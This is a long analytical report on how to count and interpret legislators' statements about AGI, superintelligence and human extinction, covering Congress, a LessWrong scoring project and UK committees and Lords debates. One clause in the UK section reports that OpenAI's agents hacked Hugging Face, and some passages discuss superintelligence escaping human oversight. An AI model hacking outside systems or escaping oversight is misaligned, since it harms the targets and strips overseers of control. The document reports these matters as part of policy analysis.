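Quotations from Sherman, Sanders and others don't show how common their views are among the 535 members of Congress. Counting can help because it applies one rule to every member, including those journalists never quote. Researchers measure what speakers say by counting or classifying passages in large collections of text, an approach they call "text as data". No published study appears to have counted references to AGI, superintelligence or human extinction across the full record of any legislature. The closest attempt used AI models to score every member of Congress in January 2026. Larger studies have measured talk about AI in general, or about AI and jobs.

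### How to build a count

The number of members of Congress found to have raised AGI, and whether that number appears to be growing, depends heavily on which records a researcher searches. *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (2026), for example, used floor speeches from 1873 to 2024. Floor speeches alone would miss what Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda said, because they spoke at a hearing. *CoCoHD* (2024) covers hearings, but a dataset of formal hearings could still leave out the April 2026 roundtable where, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min, each lawmaker aired anxieties about AI.

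The researcher then needs a list of words to search for. A search for "AGI" and "superintelligence" would miss Sherman's 2007 speech if he said only "engineered intelligence". Chueri and Törnberg (2026) started with broad lists for *Meeting the Coming Wave*, their study of speeches in 33 parliaments. They reasoned that researchers can remove irrelevant speeches later but can't recover ones the search missed.

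A broad list of search terms returns many false matches. In Congress, "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income, a figure on American tax returns, so a debate on tax credits could produce dozens of hits. "Extinction" matches speeches about endangered species, and "existential" matches Gallagher's remarks about the struggle with the Chinese Communist Party. Requiring "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the same passage would remove most of the tax and wildlife speeches, but someone would still have to read the remaining passages to catch claims that losing the AI race to China is an existential threat.

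These choices take time. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes a project to show how British MPs talked about artificial intelligence between 2015 and 2022. The researchers expected to need only a few lines of code, but were still writing about the project half a year later. They had to make many decisions about filtering, cut-offs and which common words to ignore, and could not know beforehand which techniques would be useful.

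Hearings also mix members' remarks with witnesses' testimony. *C-QUERI* (2025) is a dataset that separates members' questions from witnesses' answers in congressional hearings, with human checks on key steps. This separation can greatly change the results. In the June 2025 hearing on China, researchers would find one hit if they counted hearings and four if they counted members who named AGI or superintelligence, while a word count would mostly measure Beall's testimony. The separation can still fail when a transcript names the wrong speaker, as that hearing's did. For floor speeches, researchers usually remove the presiding officer's remarks, procedural business, duplicates and very short speeches.

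Next, the researcher divides the number of mentions by the total amount of speech. If members mentioned AGI in 40 of 20,000 speeches one year and 60 of 40,000 the next, the number of mentions would rise by half, but the rate would fall from 2 to 1.5 per thousand speeches.

The researcher still has to work out what each speaker meant. A member who mentions extinction may be asserting the danger, repeating a witness or dismissing a film cliché, as Obernolte did with robots and lasers. Language models can now sort such passages. In *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, Kubli (2025) had a model summarise texts and propose categories, which researchers then merged, refined or discarded. Its example categories for European Parliament debates include "AI Risks" and "AI Impact on Work". "AI Risks" would cover both biased hiring software and human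 extinction, so a study of extinction would need a narrower category.

Judging a speaker's stance is harder than finding the topic. Irani, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates*, applied their software to congressional hearings from 2005 to 2023. In earlier benchmark tests, the software had F1 scores of 80 to 86 percent for detecting arguments but only 71 to 78 percent for identifying their stance. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged passages that belong in the category) with recall (the share of passages in the category that the software flags).

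Finally, people who can't see the model's answers should code a sample by hand. The sample has to include passages that the model rejected, since checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but no misses. Researchers should also choose the model and its instructions in advance. Anyone who tries several versions may, knowingly or not, keep the one that gives the result they expected. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) is named after this danger.

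### Scoring every member of Congress

On 16 January 2026, a user called zroe1 published *What Washington Says About AGI* on LessWrong, an online forum where many users worry about AI. The author had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for public statements on AI by every current member of Congress. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. The author compared the scores with ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress. Repeating the exercise would cost about $300.

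Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members of Congress (28 percent), and the author left them out of the charts. Roughly 20 members counted as "AGI-pilled", forum slang for taking AGI seriously. AGI scores showed no obvious split by ideology, but most of the members who scored highest on existential risk were Democrats. To score existential risk, the author told GPT-4o to look for a danger to humanity and "not just the US", which should have excluded members who fear only a Chinese victory.

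*What Washington Says About AGI* describes summarising people's beliefs as subjective and noisy, and says that AI wrote much of the code without close supervision. The author checked many of the quotations and found very few errors, but only spot-checked the scores. In the comments, the author agreed that a second pass to verify the results would be good, and called the scoring "pretty noisy" but with much more signal than noise.

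The scoring method can also hide uncertainty in the model's output. Each member's score was an average of the scores GPT-4o might have given, weighted by their probability. If GPT-4o was equally likely to answer 90 or 30, the member would receive 60. That score suggests moderate interest in AGI, although both possible answers pointed to either strong interest or little.

The author noticed that moderates in Congress seemed less worried about existential risk than members at either extreme. A reader pointed out that few members are moderates and few are worried, so a chart would show hardly any worried moderates even if ideology made no difference. The author still suspected the pattern was real but acknowledged there was no strong evidence for it.

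### Testing the list against its quotations

The post names 21 members as taking AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders. The list includes a quotation from each except Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican. Only four of those 20 quotations clearly refer to AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. They come from Sherman, Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican who said that AGI might be the finish line of the AI race. The author's data file contains further quotations, so a label may be right even where the published evidence is weak. The table shows some doubtful cases.

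| Member | Label on safety | Evidence in the list | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Burlison (Republican) | Not worried, focused on China | AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies | AI is important, with or without AGI |
| Brett Guthrie (Republican) | Focused on China | Winning in AI matters as much as the dollar's reserve status | The race is important |
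| Mike Rounds (Republican) | Somewhat worried | Criminals could use AI to create pandemics | Fear of misuse, which doesn't require AGI |
| Dan Crenshaw (Republican) | Possibly worried | A 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI extinction | Interest in the subject |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat) | Worried, on limited evidence | A question to a witness about loss of control | Some concern, prompted by testimony |
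| Bruce Westerman (Republican) | Not necessarily worried | Humankind might have been better off without discovering AI | Possibly more worry than the label allows |
| Don Beyer (Democrat) | Mostly worried | Even a one-in-1,000 chance of the end of humanity deserves attention | Serious concern, even at a very low probability |

Beyer's quotation is unusual because it includes a number, which he offered as a hypothetical rather than as his own estimate. Most of the national security practitioners who put the chance of extinction below 1 percent could have agreed with him, and the scoring would then have made them look alarmed.

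The doubtful cases also affect the comparison between parties. The post describes seven of the 21 as mainly or only concerned with China: six Republicans and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. Ricketts is the only one of the seven whose quotation mentions AGI. Without the other six, the list would have nine Democrats, Sanders and five Republicans. The list is therefore evenly balanced only if enthusiasm for the AI race counts as taking AGI seriously. Removing those six doesn't overturn the finding of no party split, which is based on the scores of all the members with quotations, but GPT-4o may have made the same mistake in those scores.

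The split on existential risk fits the list better. The post describes eight of the ten Democrats, Sanders, and two Republicans (Hawley and Moran) as at least mostly worried about safety.

The results also date from January 2026, before several events that may have changed what members say. On 3 September, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A new search would probably find more than 20 members, especially after the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation.

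### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

When few people hold a view, even an accurate classifier can produce a misleading count. Suppose a model flags 5 percent of the 535 members as worried about extinction. Suppose also that it flags 80 percent of those who have really voiced that worry (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 98 percent of those who haven't (its specificity). The flagged group then includes some members from both groups:

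flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78 = 3.8 percent

So about 21 members would really have voiced the worry, although the model flagged about 27. On average, it would correctly flag 16.5 of the 21 and wrongly flag 10.3 of the other 514, so more than a third of the flagged members would be false positives.

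The answer depends heavily on specificity. The table holds the flagged share at 5 percent and sensitivity at 80 percent, and all its figures are invented.

| Specificity | True share | Members | False positives among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1% | 27 | 19% |
| 98% | 3.8% | 21 | 38% |
| 97% | 2.6% | 14 | 58% |
| 95% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

With 95 percent specificity, the model could flag 27 members in a Congress where nobody had voiced the worry. It would be hard to rule out specificity this low with a small human check. Among 100 members who hadn't voiced the worry, the model would make about two mistakes at 98 percent specificity and five at 95 percent, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

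The formula corrects the total but can't show which members the model got wrong. It also assumes that the error rates are the same for everyone. If the model wrongly flags talk of an existential race with China, and Republicans talk that way more often, it will wrongly flag more Republicans and skew the comparison between parties. The LessWrong project has no published sensitivity or specificity, so nobody can apply the correction to its count of 20 or so members. But Congress is small enough that two people could read Claude's file on every member and code each one independently.

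### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg's study is much larger and better tested, but it measures something different, how often speeches link AI to work. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026, excluding procedural remarks and those of the chair. They used word lists in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify each one in its original language. It classified 5,317 as linking AI to work, or about one in 285 of all the speeches collected.

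Candidate AI speeches rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026, and the proportion of them about work rose from 18 to 34 percent. Speeches about AI and work therefore grew from about 0.2 percent of all speeches to about 0.6 percent.

To test the model, the lead human coder read 538 speeches. The model agreed with the coder on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8 percent of cases, with a precision of 96.9 percent and a recall of 95.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.947 out of a possible 1. A second coder read 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, and agreement fell to 85.8 percent, with a kappa of 0.679.

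These scores probably describe only the second stage of the search. Based on the published figures, about 161 of the 538 test speeches, or 30 percent, concerned AI and work. That is close to the 27 percent among the 19,411 candidate speeches and far above the 0.35 percent among all speeches, so the test speeches apparently came from the candidate speeches. If so, the 95.7 percent recall excludes speeches that the word lists missed.

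Chueri and Törnberg also withheld each speaker's party from the model so that it couldn't rely on stereotypes. This helps, but the wording of a speech can still reveal the party. *CoCoHD* cites research by Bayram and colleagues in which word choice was enough to predict a speaker's party.

Parties discussed AI and work about equally often but described AI's effects on work very differently. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Among liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties, 80 to 86 percent of such speeches described an opportunity and about a third described a threat (some did both). Greens described a threat more often than an opportunity, while social democrats described both about equally often. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55 percent were adoption and investment, 22 percent regulation or restriction,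 21 percent training and 2 percent compensation for workers.

Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and favour investment, even after the researchers accounted for party family, country and year. Opposition parties more often described AI as a threat and favoured regulation. Ministers may feel pressure to sound confident about a technology their government promotes, or parties that are more hopeful about AI may be more likely to win office. If the first explanation is right, ministers who lost an election would sound more worried even if their views had not changed.

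These results don't measure belief in AGI, loss of control or extinction. In an exploratory analysis, 53 percent of the material about threats concerned lost jobs and income, and the rest concerned control of workers, falling behind in the AI economy and gaps in skills. A radical-left MP who fears for warehouse workers may also think AGI is a marketing term. The study covers only debates in lower houses and single-chamber parliaments, so it leaves out Sanders's speeches in the Senate, Lord Fairfax's in the Lords and every committee hearing.

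Chueri and Törnberg's data could still help count mentions of AGI. About 14,000 of the candidate speeches were not about work, and these probably include many speeches about superintelligence. Chueri and Törnberg plan to release their data on publication, so another team could search those speeches using new categories.

### Mentions, witnesses and themes

The longest-running count covers AI as a whole. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reported 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024. That was 21 percent more than the 1,557 in 2023 and over nine times the number in 2016.

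These figures depend heavily on what counts as a mention. Chueri and Törnberg found an average of about 5,800 candidate speeches a year in fewer than half as many countries as Stanford covered. Their word lists were broader, and Stanford may have counted a whole debate as one mention however many speakers discussed AI. Stanford's total is also not divided by the amount of speech, so longer debates would raise it. It counts a warning about extinction the same as praise for a hospital's new scanner.

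The policy chapter of the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), measures attention in Congress by the number of witnesses at hearings on AI and has no section on mentions. There were 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share rose from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37 percent in the current one, while academics' share fell from 26 to 15 percent. Committees choose their witnesses, so these numbers reflect what committee leaders wanted to hear about and from whom, not whether members believed the testimony.

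ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, which draws on a database of AI laws and policies, classifies legislative documents in more detail. More of them propose measures such as government support or new institutions than directly address AI's risks. Its summary has no separate figure for AGI or extinction.

Close reading can show how ideas move from witnesses to members. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from the six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. Industry witnesses often expressed three ideas that senators then repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI protects American values.

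Senators sometimes dropped witnesses' caveats. Altman hoped that AI would one day help cure cancer but said that current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". If senators repeat warnings about extinction in the same way, they may sound more certain than the experts who gave the warnings.

Leach also quotes Senator Blumenthal saying that "superhuman AI" might be only "a couple of years away". Senators rarely give timelines, and a search for "AGI" or "superintelligence" would miss this one.

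The study can't show how common any of these views were. Leach looked for shared ideas that serve industry's interests, which makes a senator's doubts or fears less likely to stand out. Leach also gives 21 witnesses in one place but says in another that ten of 16 represented industry. If there were 21, ten would be slightly under half, which doesn't fit the claim that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry.

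### What a rising count would mean

Counts of this kind mainly measure how much attention a subject gets. If members mention AGI twice as often next year, it could be because they fear it, because voters ask about it or because a committee held more hearings. Silence is just as ambiguous, since the 151 members for whom Claude found nothing could include both worried members and members who have never considered the question.

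The words in a legislative record are sometimes not the speaker's own. Lord Fairfax opened his January 2026 speech on superintelligence by thanking ControlAI for its support in preparing it, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). If a campaign group helped ten peers in this way, a count would record ten speeches, but much of the wording might come from one office. A phrase such as "existential risk" may also enter a motion because a chatbot suggested it. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) identified at least one AI-generated paragraph in over 15 percent of British parliamentary motions and over 9 percent of Swedish ones by 2026.

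Counts are better evidence of belief when they follow the same people over time. A reader of the LessWrong post who had recently started working in policy advised comparing what politicians say with how they vote, since a member can voice concern about a danger and then oppose every bill that addresses it. If researchers also recorded when each member first raised loss of control, and whether a witness or a news story had prompted it, they could apply Converse's test of unprompted interest to all of Congress. Sherman's entry would begin in 2007 or earlier, provided the word list included "engineered intelligence".

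## UK parliamentary inquiries, debates and ministers' answers

Much of what the British Parliament has published on AI comes from select committees, cross-party groups of about a dozen members who investigate a subject and agree on a joint report. Most of the rest is debates and ministers' answers. The frankest statements about human extinction come from the House of Lords in early 2026, though few peers took part.

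### How a committee agrees its findings

An inquiry usually begins with a call for written evidence. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers, set a deadline of 5 September 2025 for one inquiry, according to its web page, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee received more than 70 submissions. It then questioned academics, campaigners, companies, regulators and the minister for AI over ten sessions, according to its final report, also called *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

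Committee staff draft a report for the chair, and members go through it in private. A member who objects can propose an amendment and force a vote, which the minutes record. Chairs usually try to avoid votes because ministers find a unanimous report harder to dismiss. If three members firmly believe a claim and two others would vote against it, the claim will probably be softened or dropped. The published report therefore shows what the members could agree on, and may omit or weaken claims that individual members believe.

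The government then has two months to reply. In June 2026 it responded to each conclusion and recommendation from the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, often by describing work already under way. Such replies show what the government is willing to do, but not necessarily how likely ministers think a danger is.

### What the human rights committee heard and what it published

Lord Alton, who chaired the human rights committee for most of its inquiry, took extinction seriously enough to raise it himself. Alton (2025) records in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* that he quoted Stephen Hawking's and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about existential threats while chairing a session that autumn.

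On 17 December 2025 the committee heard from two American professors with different expectations. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, cited prediction markets that put human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, and thought a 90 percent chance of this was reasonable. He expected superintelligence soon afterwards and said that nobody knew how to control it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI's effects on work and education, thought AI would more likely be very good at some tasks and too weak at others to replace people completely. But he would not dismiss a small chance of massively destructive superintelligence, and pointed out that forecasters had badly underestimated AI before. In 2022 the best of them gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did win gold.

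Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had been sent a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), he asked the professors to rate, from one to ten, how worried they were about superintelligence as a threat to the right to life. Yampolskiy answered "Eleven" and Mollick said four or five. Swayne also asked whether people should stock up and build a bunker. He had read only the book's introduction and may have been joking, so his questions are better evidence of curiosity than of fear. When Yampolskiy said that companies were building something they could not control, Baroness Lawrence replied, "That is scary stuff." Her reaction is more revealing because she could not have prepared it, though she may have been frightened only for a moment.

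The committee's report came out nine months later. Its summary focuses on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress when AI harms them, and does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. It calls for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The right to life has no heading of its own in the contents list.

By then the chair was Alex Sobel, a Labour MP whose own view was much starker. That summer, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he had written that if anyone built superintelligence with methods like today's, "nobody will control it once it exists". He planned to introduce a bill to ban it. In the press notice for the report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he said only that Britain was unprepared for AI's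 consequences "however potentially dire they may be". The report itself gave no sign that he wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

The omission doesn't show that the other members disagreed with Sobel. They may have thought that superintelligence fell outside a human rights inquiry, or that they had stronger evidence about facial recognition. Also, only three of the 12 members named in the report, Alton, Swayne and the Conservative peer Lord Murray, had been at the hearing to question Yampolskiy. The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

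### What other committees concluded

Earlier committees had addressed extinction more directly. In August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report listing 12 challenges for governing AI. One was that some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and that if it is, governance would have to protect national security. Because the MPs attributed the fear to "some people" and made their advice conditional, a member who thought the risk was zero could have agreed to the text. The final report, *Governance of AI* (2024), argued that the government's short-term task was to build public trust so that AI could bring its promised benefits.

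The government replied in January 2025, after a general election had brought Labour to power, so the ministers who answered were not those the committee had questioned. A briefing by the House of Lords Library, which provides research for peers, cites the reply in describing a government unit that coordinates work on AI risks, including loss of control. The unit is evidence of preparation, but not of how likely ministers thought a loss of control was.

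The Lords Communications and Digital Committee was much more specific in its February 2024 report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It thought a catastrophe with thousands of deaths in the UK and tens of billions of pounds in damage was not likely within three years, but could not be ruled out. It judged existential risks almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within a decade. The committee warned that there might be no early sign of a rapid and uncontrollable spread of dangerous capabilities, and called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

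Those reassuring phrases leave room for a lot of risk. British intelligence analysts use "almost certain" for probabilities of at least 95 percent and "highly likely" for 80 to 90 percent. If the committee meant the same, it allowed up to a 5 percent chance of an existential disaster by early 2027 and a 10 to 20 percent chance by 2034. By comparison, most national security practitioners in the 2026 American survey put the risk of extinction over 50 years below 1 percent. The peers may not have had any numbers in mind, and "existential" can include disasters that people survive, but members who were quite worried and members who weren't could both have accepted the wording.

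The most recent report came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026. Its inquiry had opened on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The chair, Labour's Liam Byrne, said afterwards that MPs had heard "whistleblower warnings about the catastrophic risks that lie ahead", according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The joint report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), was more restrained. It lists loss of control alongside misuse and cyberattacks as risks that may outpace people's ability to understand and reduce them. Its summary doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction.

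The committee's seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats agreed that Britain's framework for AI safety had ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment. The first gap was that nobody had defined how much risk is acceptable. The committee left that decision to the government, so its members could support the report without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The government's reply is due in January 2027.

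*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), a July 2026 column in *Fortune*, reported that politicians in London "increasingly think so". It described a campaign by the group ControlAI, backed by more than 125 parliamentarians, that asks the government to recognise superintelligence as such a threat. The government had not done so, and the Labour peer Baroness Berger, one of the campaign's leaders, said she still hoped it would. No committee appears to have found that AI is a national and global security threat, although the column's headline could give that impression.

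### Two Lords debates on superintelligence

On 8 January 2026, after a warning from the head of MI5, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a short debate on whether advanced AI would remain controllable. Fairfax asked the government to say publicly that superintelligence threatens human extinction and to prevent its development in Britain (Hansard, 2026).

ControlAI had helped Fairfax prepare the speech, so its wording is weak evidence of what he thinks. But he told peers that he first spoke on the subject in the House in his 20s, after reading the book *The Silicon Idol*, and returned to it two years before this debate. If he is right, his concern predates the campaign by decades. Like Brad Sherman in Congress, he passes Converse's test of raising a subject unprompted.

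Eleven other peers spoke before the minister. Baroness Cass, who sits with no party, agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said but feared the world had less than the five years he gave it. "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried," she added, which suggests her belief depends heavily on theirs. Baroness Ritchie, from Labour, credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight.

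Others had different worries. Baroness Kidron thought AI would escape control because people had built systems in which nobody was responsible, not "because it suddenly becomes clever". Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, spoke about deepfakes, fraud and business confidence. Baroness Bennett, a Green, was the only open sceptic about AGI. She said there was a lot of hype about it and cited experts who doubt that language models could reach it without physical bodies. But she was also worried about AI, and spent most of her speech on how badly a society that relies on it would cope with a power cut.

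On 29 January Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. He made the case again a few weeks later (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister did, five favoured a moratorium or a ban, including both Liberal Democrats and the Bishop of Hereford. The other five opposed a moratorium or doubted that it would work.

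Three peers who objected to a moratorium on superintelligence might have voted the same way, but for different reasons, so their objections are weak evidence of how dangerous they think it is. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, feared "a catastrophe for humanity" and called a moratorium highly desirable, but thought it impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservative front bench, accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10 percent, but was more afraid that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West held back. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, hoped the government would confirm that it had no plan to suppress superintelligence, because he saw discovery as part of human nature.

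Several speakers discussed timing, but they used different terms. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that many experts expected superintelligence within five to ten years. Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor, thought that the next generation of leading models would probably reach "general AGI". According to Hansard (2026), he was using a five-level scale from Google DeepMind and meant the step from level 1, which he compared to an unskilled person, to level 2. AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks would be well above level 2, so his forecast was much less bullish than the term "AGI" suggests.

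Peers also quoted other people's estimates, and none in either debate gave a probability of their own. Fairfax said the head of Anthropic put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, cited a range of 5 to 20 percent from reviews of expert opinion.

### Whether ministers changed their line

Ministers answered on superintelligence several times in three months. Their statements about when or whether it might arrive varied more than their policy did.

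| Date | Minister | Statement about arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Lloyd, in writing | AGI and ASI are uncertain, but the possibility "must be taken seriously" |
| 8 January 2026 | Lord Leong | Some experts believe AGI could arrive by 2030 |
| 26 January | Lloyd | There is debate about whether superintelligence is achievable |
| 29 January | Lloyd | Nobody can be sure how AI will develop over the next 5, 10 or 20 years |
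| 3 February | Leong | Some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 |
| 5 March | Narayan, in writing | The government is preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress" |

On 8 January Leong referred to reaching AGI by 2030, and on 3 February to exceeding human capabilities by 2030. If he meant superintelligence, he was now giving the same date for a much harder milestone. But the February question was about superintelligence, and whoever prepared the answer may have adapted an existing line about 2030. Lloyd gave no date on either occasion in between, so the record doesn't show the government steadily moving towards earlier dates.

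Leong, a government whip, was the only minister to mention 2030. It's impossible to tell from six answers whether that was his own view or came from his briefing notes. Much of the wording clearly came from the department. On 8 January he said the government was taking a "long-term, science-led approach" and preparing for rapid AI progress with "transformative impacts on society and national security". Narayan used almost the same words in March, according to Parallel Parliament, but said "very rapid" instead of "rapid".

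In the January debate, Leong departed from the script when he said that nobody could be sure how AI would affect society over "the next five—perhaps even less than that—10 or 20 years". Lloyd used nearly the same sentence three weeks later without the aside. Leong spoke shortly after Cass had suggested that five years might be too long, so he was probably responding to her. The aside is slight evidence that he took short timelines seriously, though he may have said it only out of politeness.

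On 3 February, Leong told peers that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years", which turned a possibility that some experts accept into the government's expectation and brought the date forward. Minutes later, Lord Ranger claimed that most experts expect AGI between 2040 and 2045. Leong corrected neither of them (Hansard, 2026). He told Ranger he was "absolutely right", but went on to talk about small businesses, the subject of Ranger's question. The lack of correction can't be taken as agreement, since the two timelines are incompatible.

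Ministers were more consistent about extinction. Fairfax, Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Foster all asked the government to acknowledge an extinction or existential risk, and neither Leong nor Lloyd used either word in reply. Because they were answering direct requests, their silence is fairly good evidence that the government didn't want to acknowledge the risk, but not that ministers privately reject it. They were willing to discuss control. On 26 January Lloyd called the limits of human control "one of the most pertinent questions" for anyone thinking about superintelligence, according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

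The government's position on legislation changed more clearly. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. In March 2025 a minister was still promising a consultation, but that December the science secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill", according to the House of Lords Library. The following January, Leong said he personally thought it would be very difficult for one bill to cover everything. Ministers were moving away from a general AI law in the same months that they told Parliament AGI might be four years away. They may have doubted the forecasts, or believed them but worried more about driving companies abroad.

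### Who chooses to speak

Twenty-five peers other than ministers and whips spoke about AI across the two debates and the question sessions of 26 January and 3 February. The Lords has roughly 800 members, so even if all 25 had feared extinction, they would have been about 3 percent of the House. Only Clement-Jones spoke on all four occasions.

A single peer can secure a short debate, and the others who speak choose to take part. A peer who thinks superintelligence is science fiction has little reason to give up an afternoon for a four-minute speech. Foster said that two debates within a month showed growing concern. But ControlAI had helped both peers who opened them, so the number of debates may reflect one group's campaign more than opinion in the House. The other 97 percent of peers might agree with Fairfax, disagree with him or never have thought about it.

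In 2024 a cross-party House of Lords committee spent months on evidence and concluded that existential risk was very unlikely to materialise in the next few years. Peers sounded far more alarmed in debates two years later. Some may have changed their minds as AI improved, but worried peers may also be more likely to attend debates than to serve on committees.

What these 25 peers said did not depend much on their party. Fairfax and Goldsmith wanted to prohibit superintelligence, while their fellow Conservative Ranger doubted that AGI would arrive before 2040. Hunt and Stevenson, both Labour, disagreed about whether to stop it. Six of the 12 peers who spoke before the minister on 8 January were Conservatives and only one was Labour, but a Conservative had called the debate and Labour peers may have been reluctant to criticise their own government. On 29 January, when Hunt opened the debate,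 two Conservatives and two Labour peers spoke before the minister.

MPs are harder to compare with peers because they have mostly dealt with advanced AI in other settings. MPs face elections, so they risk more than peers by sounding eccentric, and may gain more by sounding worried if voters are worried. Some have been as blunt as Fairfax. When a bill to ban superintelligence came before the Commons in September 2026, its sponsor called the technology "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

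Other statements by MPs are less clear. In a December 2025 debate on AI safety, one MP warned that without timely regulation "we will not have a chance to get it back under control" (Westminster Brief). The MP had just discussed how to enforce existing rules on automated services, so "control" may have meant regulating an industry rather than keeping a superintelligence under human control.

The science committee's priorities also changed with events. In July 2026 it warned that Britain might lose access to its allies' AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Less than two months later, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan in a letter published by the House of Commons whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, and how confident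 the government was that companies tested their models properly before release. She did not ask how likely ministers thought a permanent loss of control was, or when they expected AGI.

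## Signatures on campaign statements and open letters

Lord Fairfax, Baroness Cass and Lord Hunt, who all spoke about superintelligence in the Lords in early 2026, have signed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters: 93 MPs and peers, and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Many more politicians signed it than spoke in the debates, but they all endorsed the same words, which ControlAI wrote. A signature's value as evidence of someone's beliefs depends on how much they had to accept to sign.

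### What a signatory accepts

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Content | Who could accept it without fearing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Anyone who knows that they said so |
| Second | Specialised AI is useful, but superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security | Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away |
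| Third | The UK should keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI | Someone who wants the government to keep its promises |

Only the statement's first paragraph mentions extinction, and it reports other people's views, so an MP who thought the scientists were wrong could sign without contradiction. Still, few MPs would want their name under a warning they found absurd, so a signature is some evidence that the MP took the warning seriously.

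In the second paragraph, signatories make their own claim about what superintelligence would do if it existed. They don't have to think anyone will build it, and the paragraph doesn't say when it might be built or define "superintelligent". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which describes a later proposal, defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". With that definition, the claim that superintelligence would threaten security would be true automatically, and even someone who thinks such systems are impossible could agree with it.

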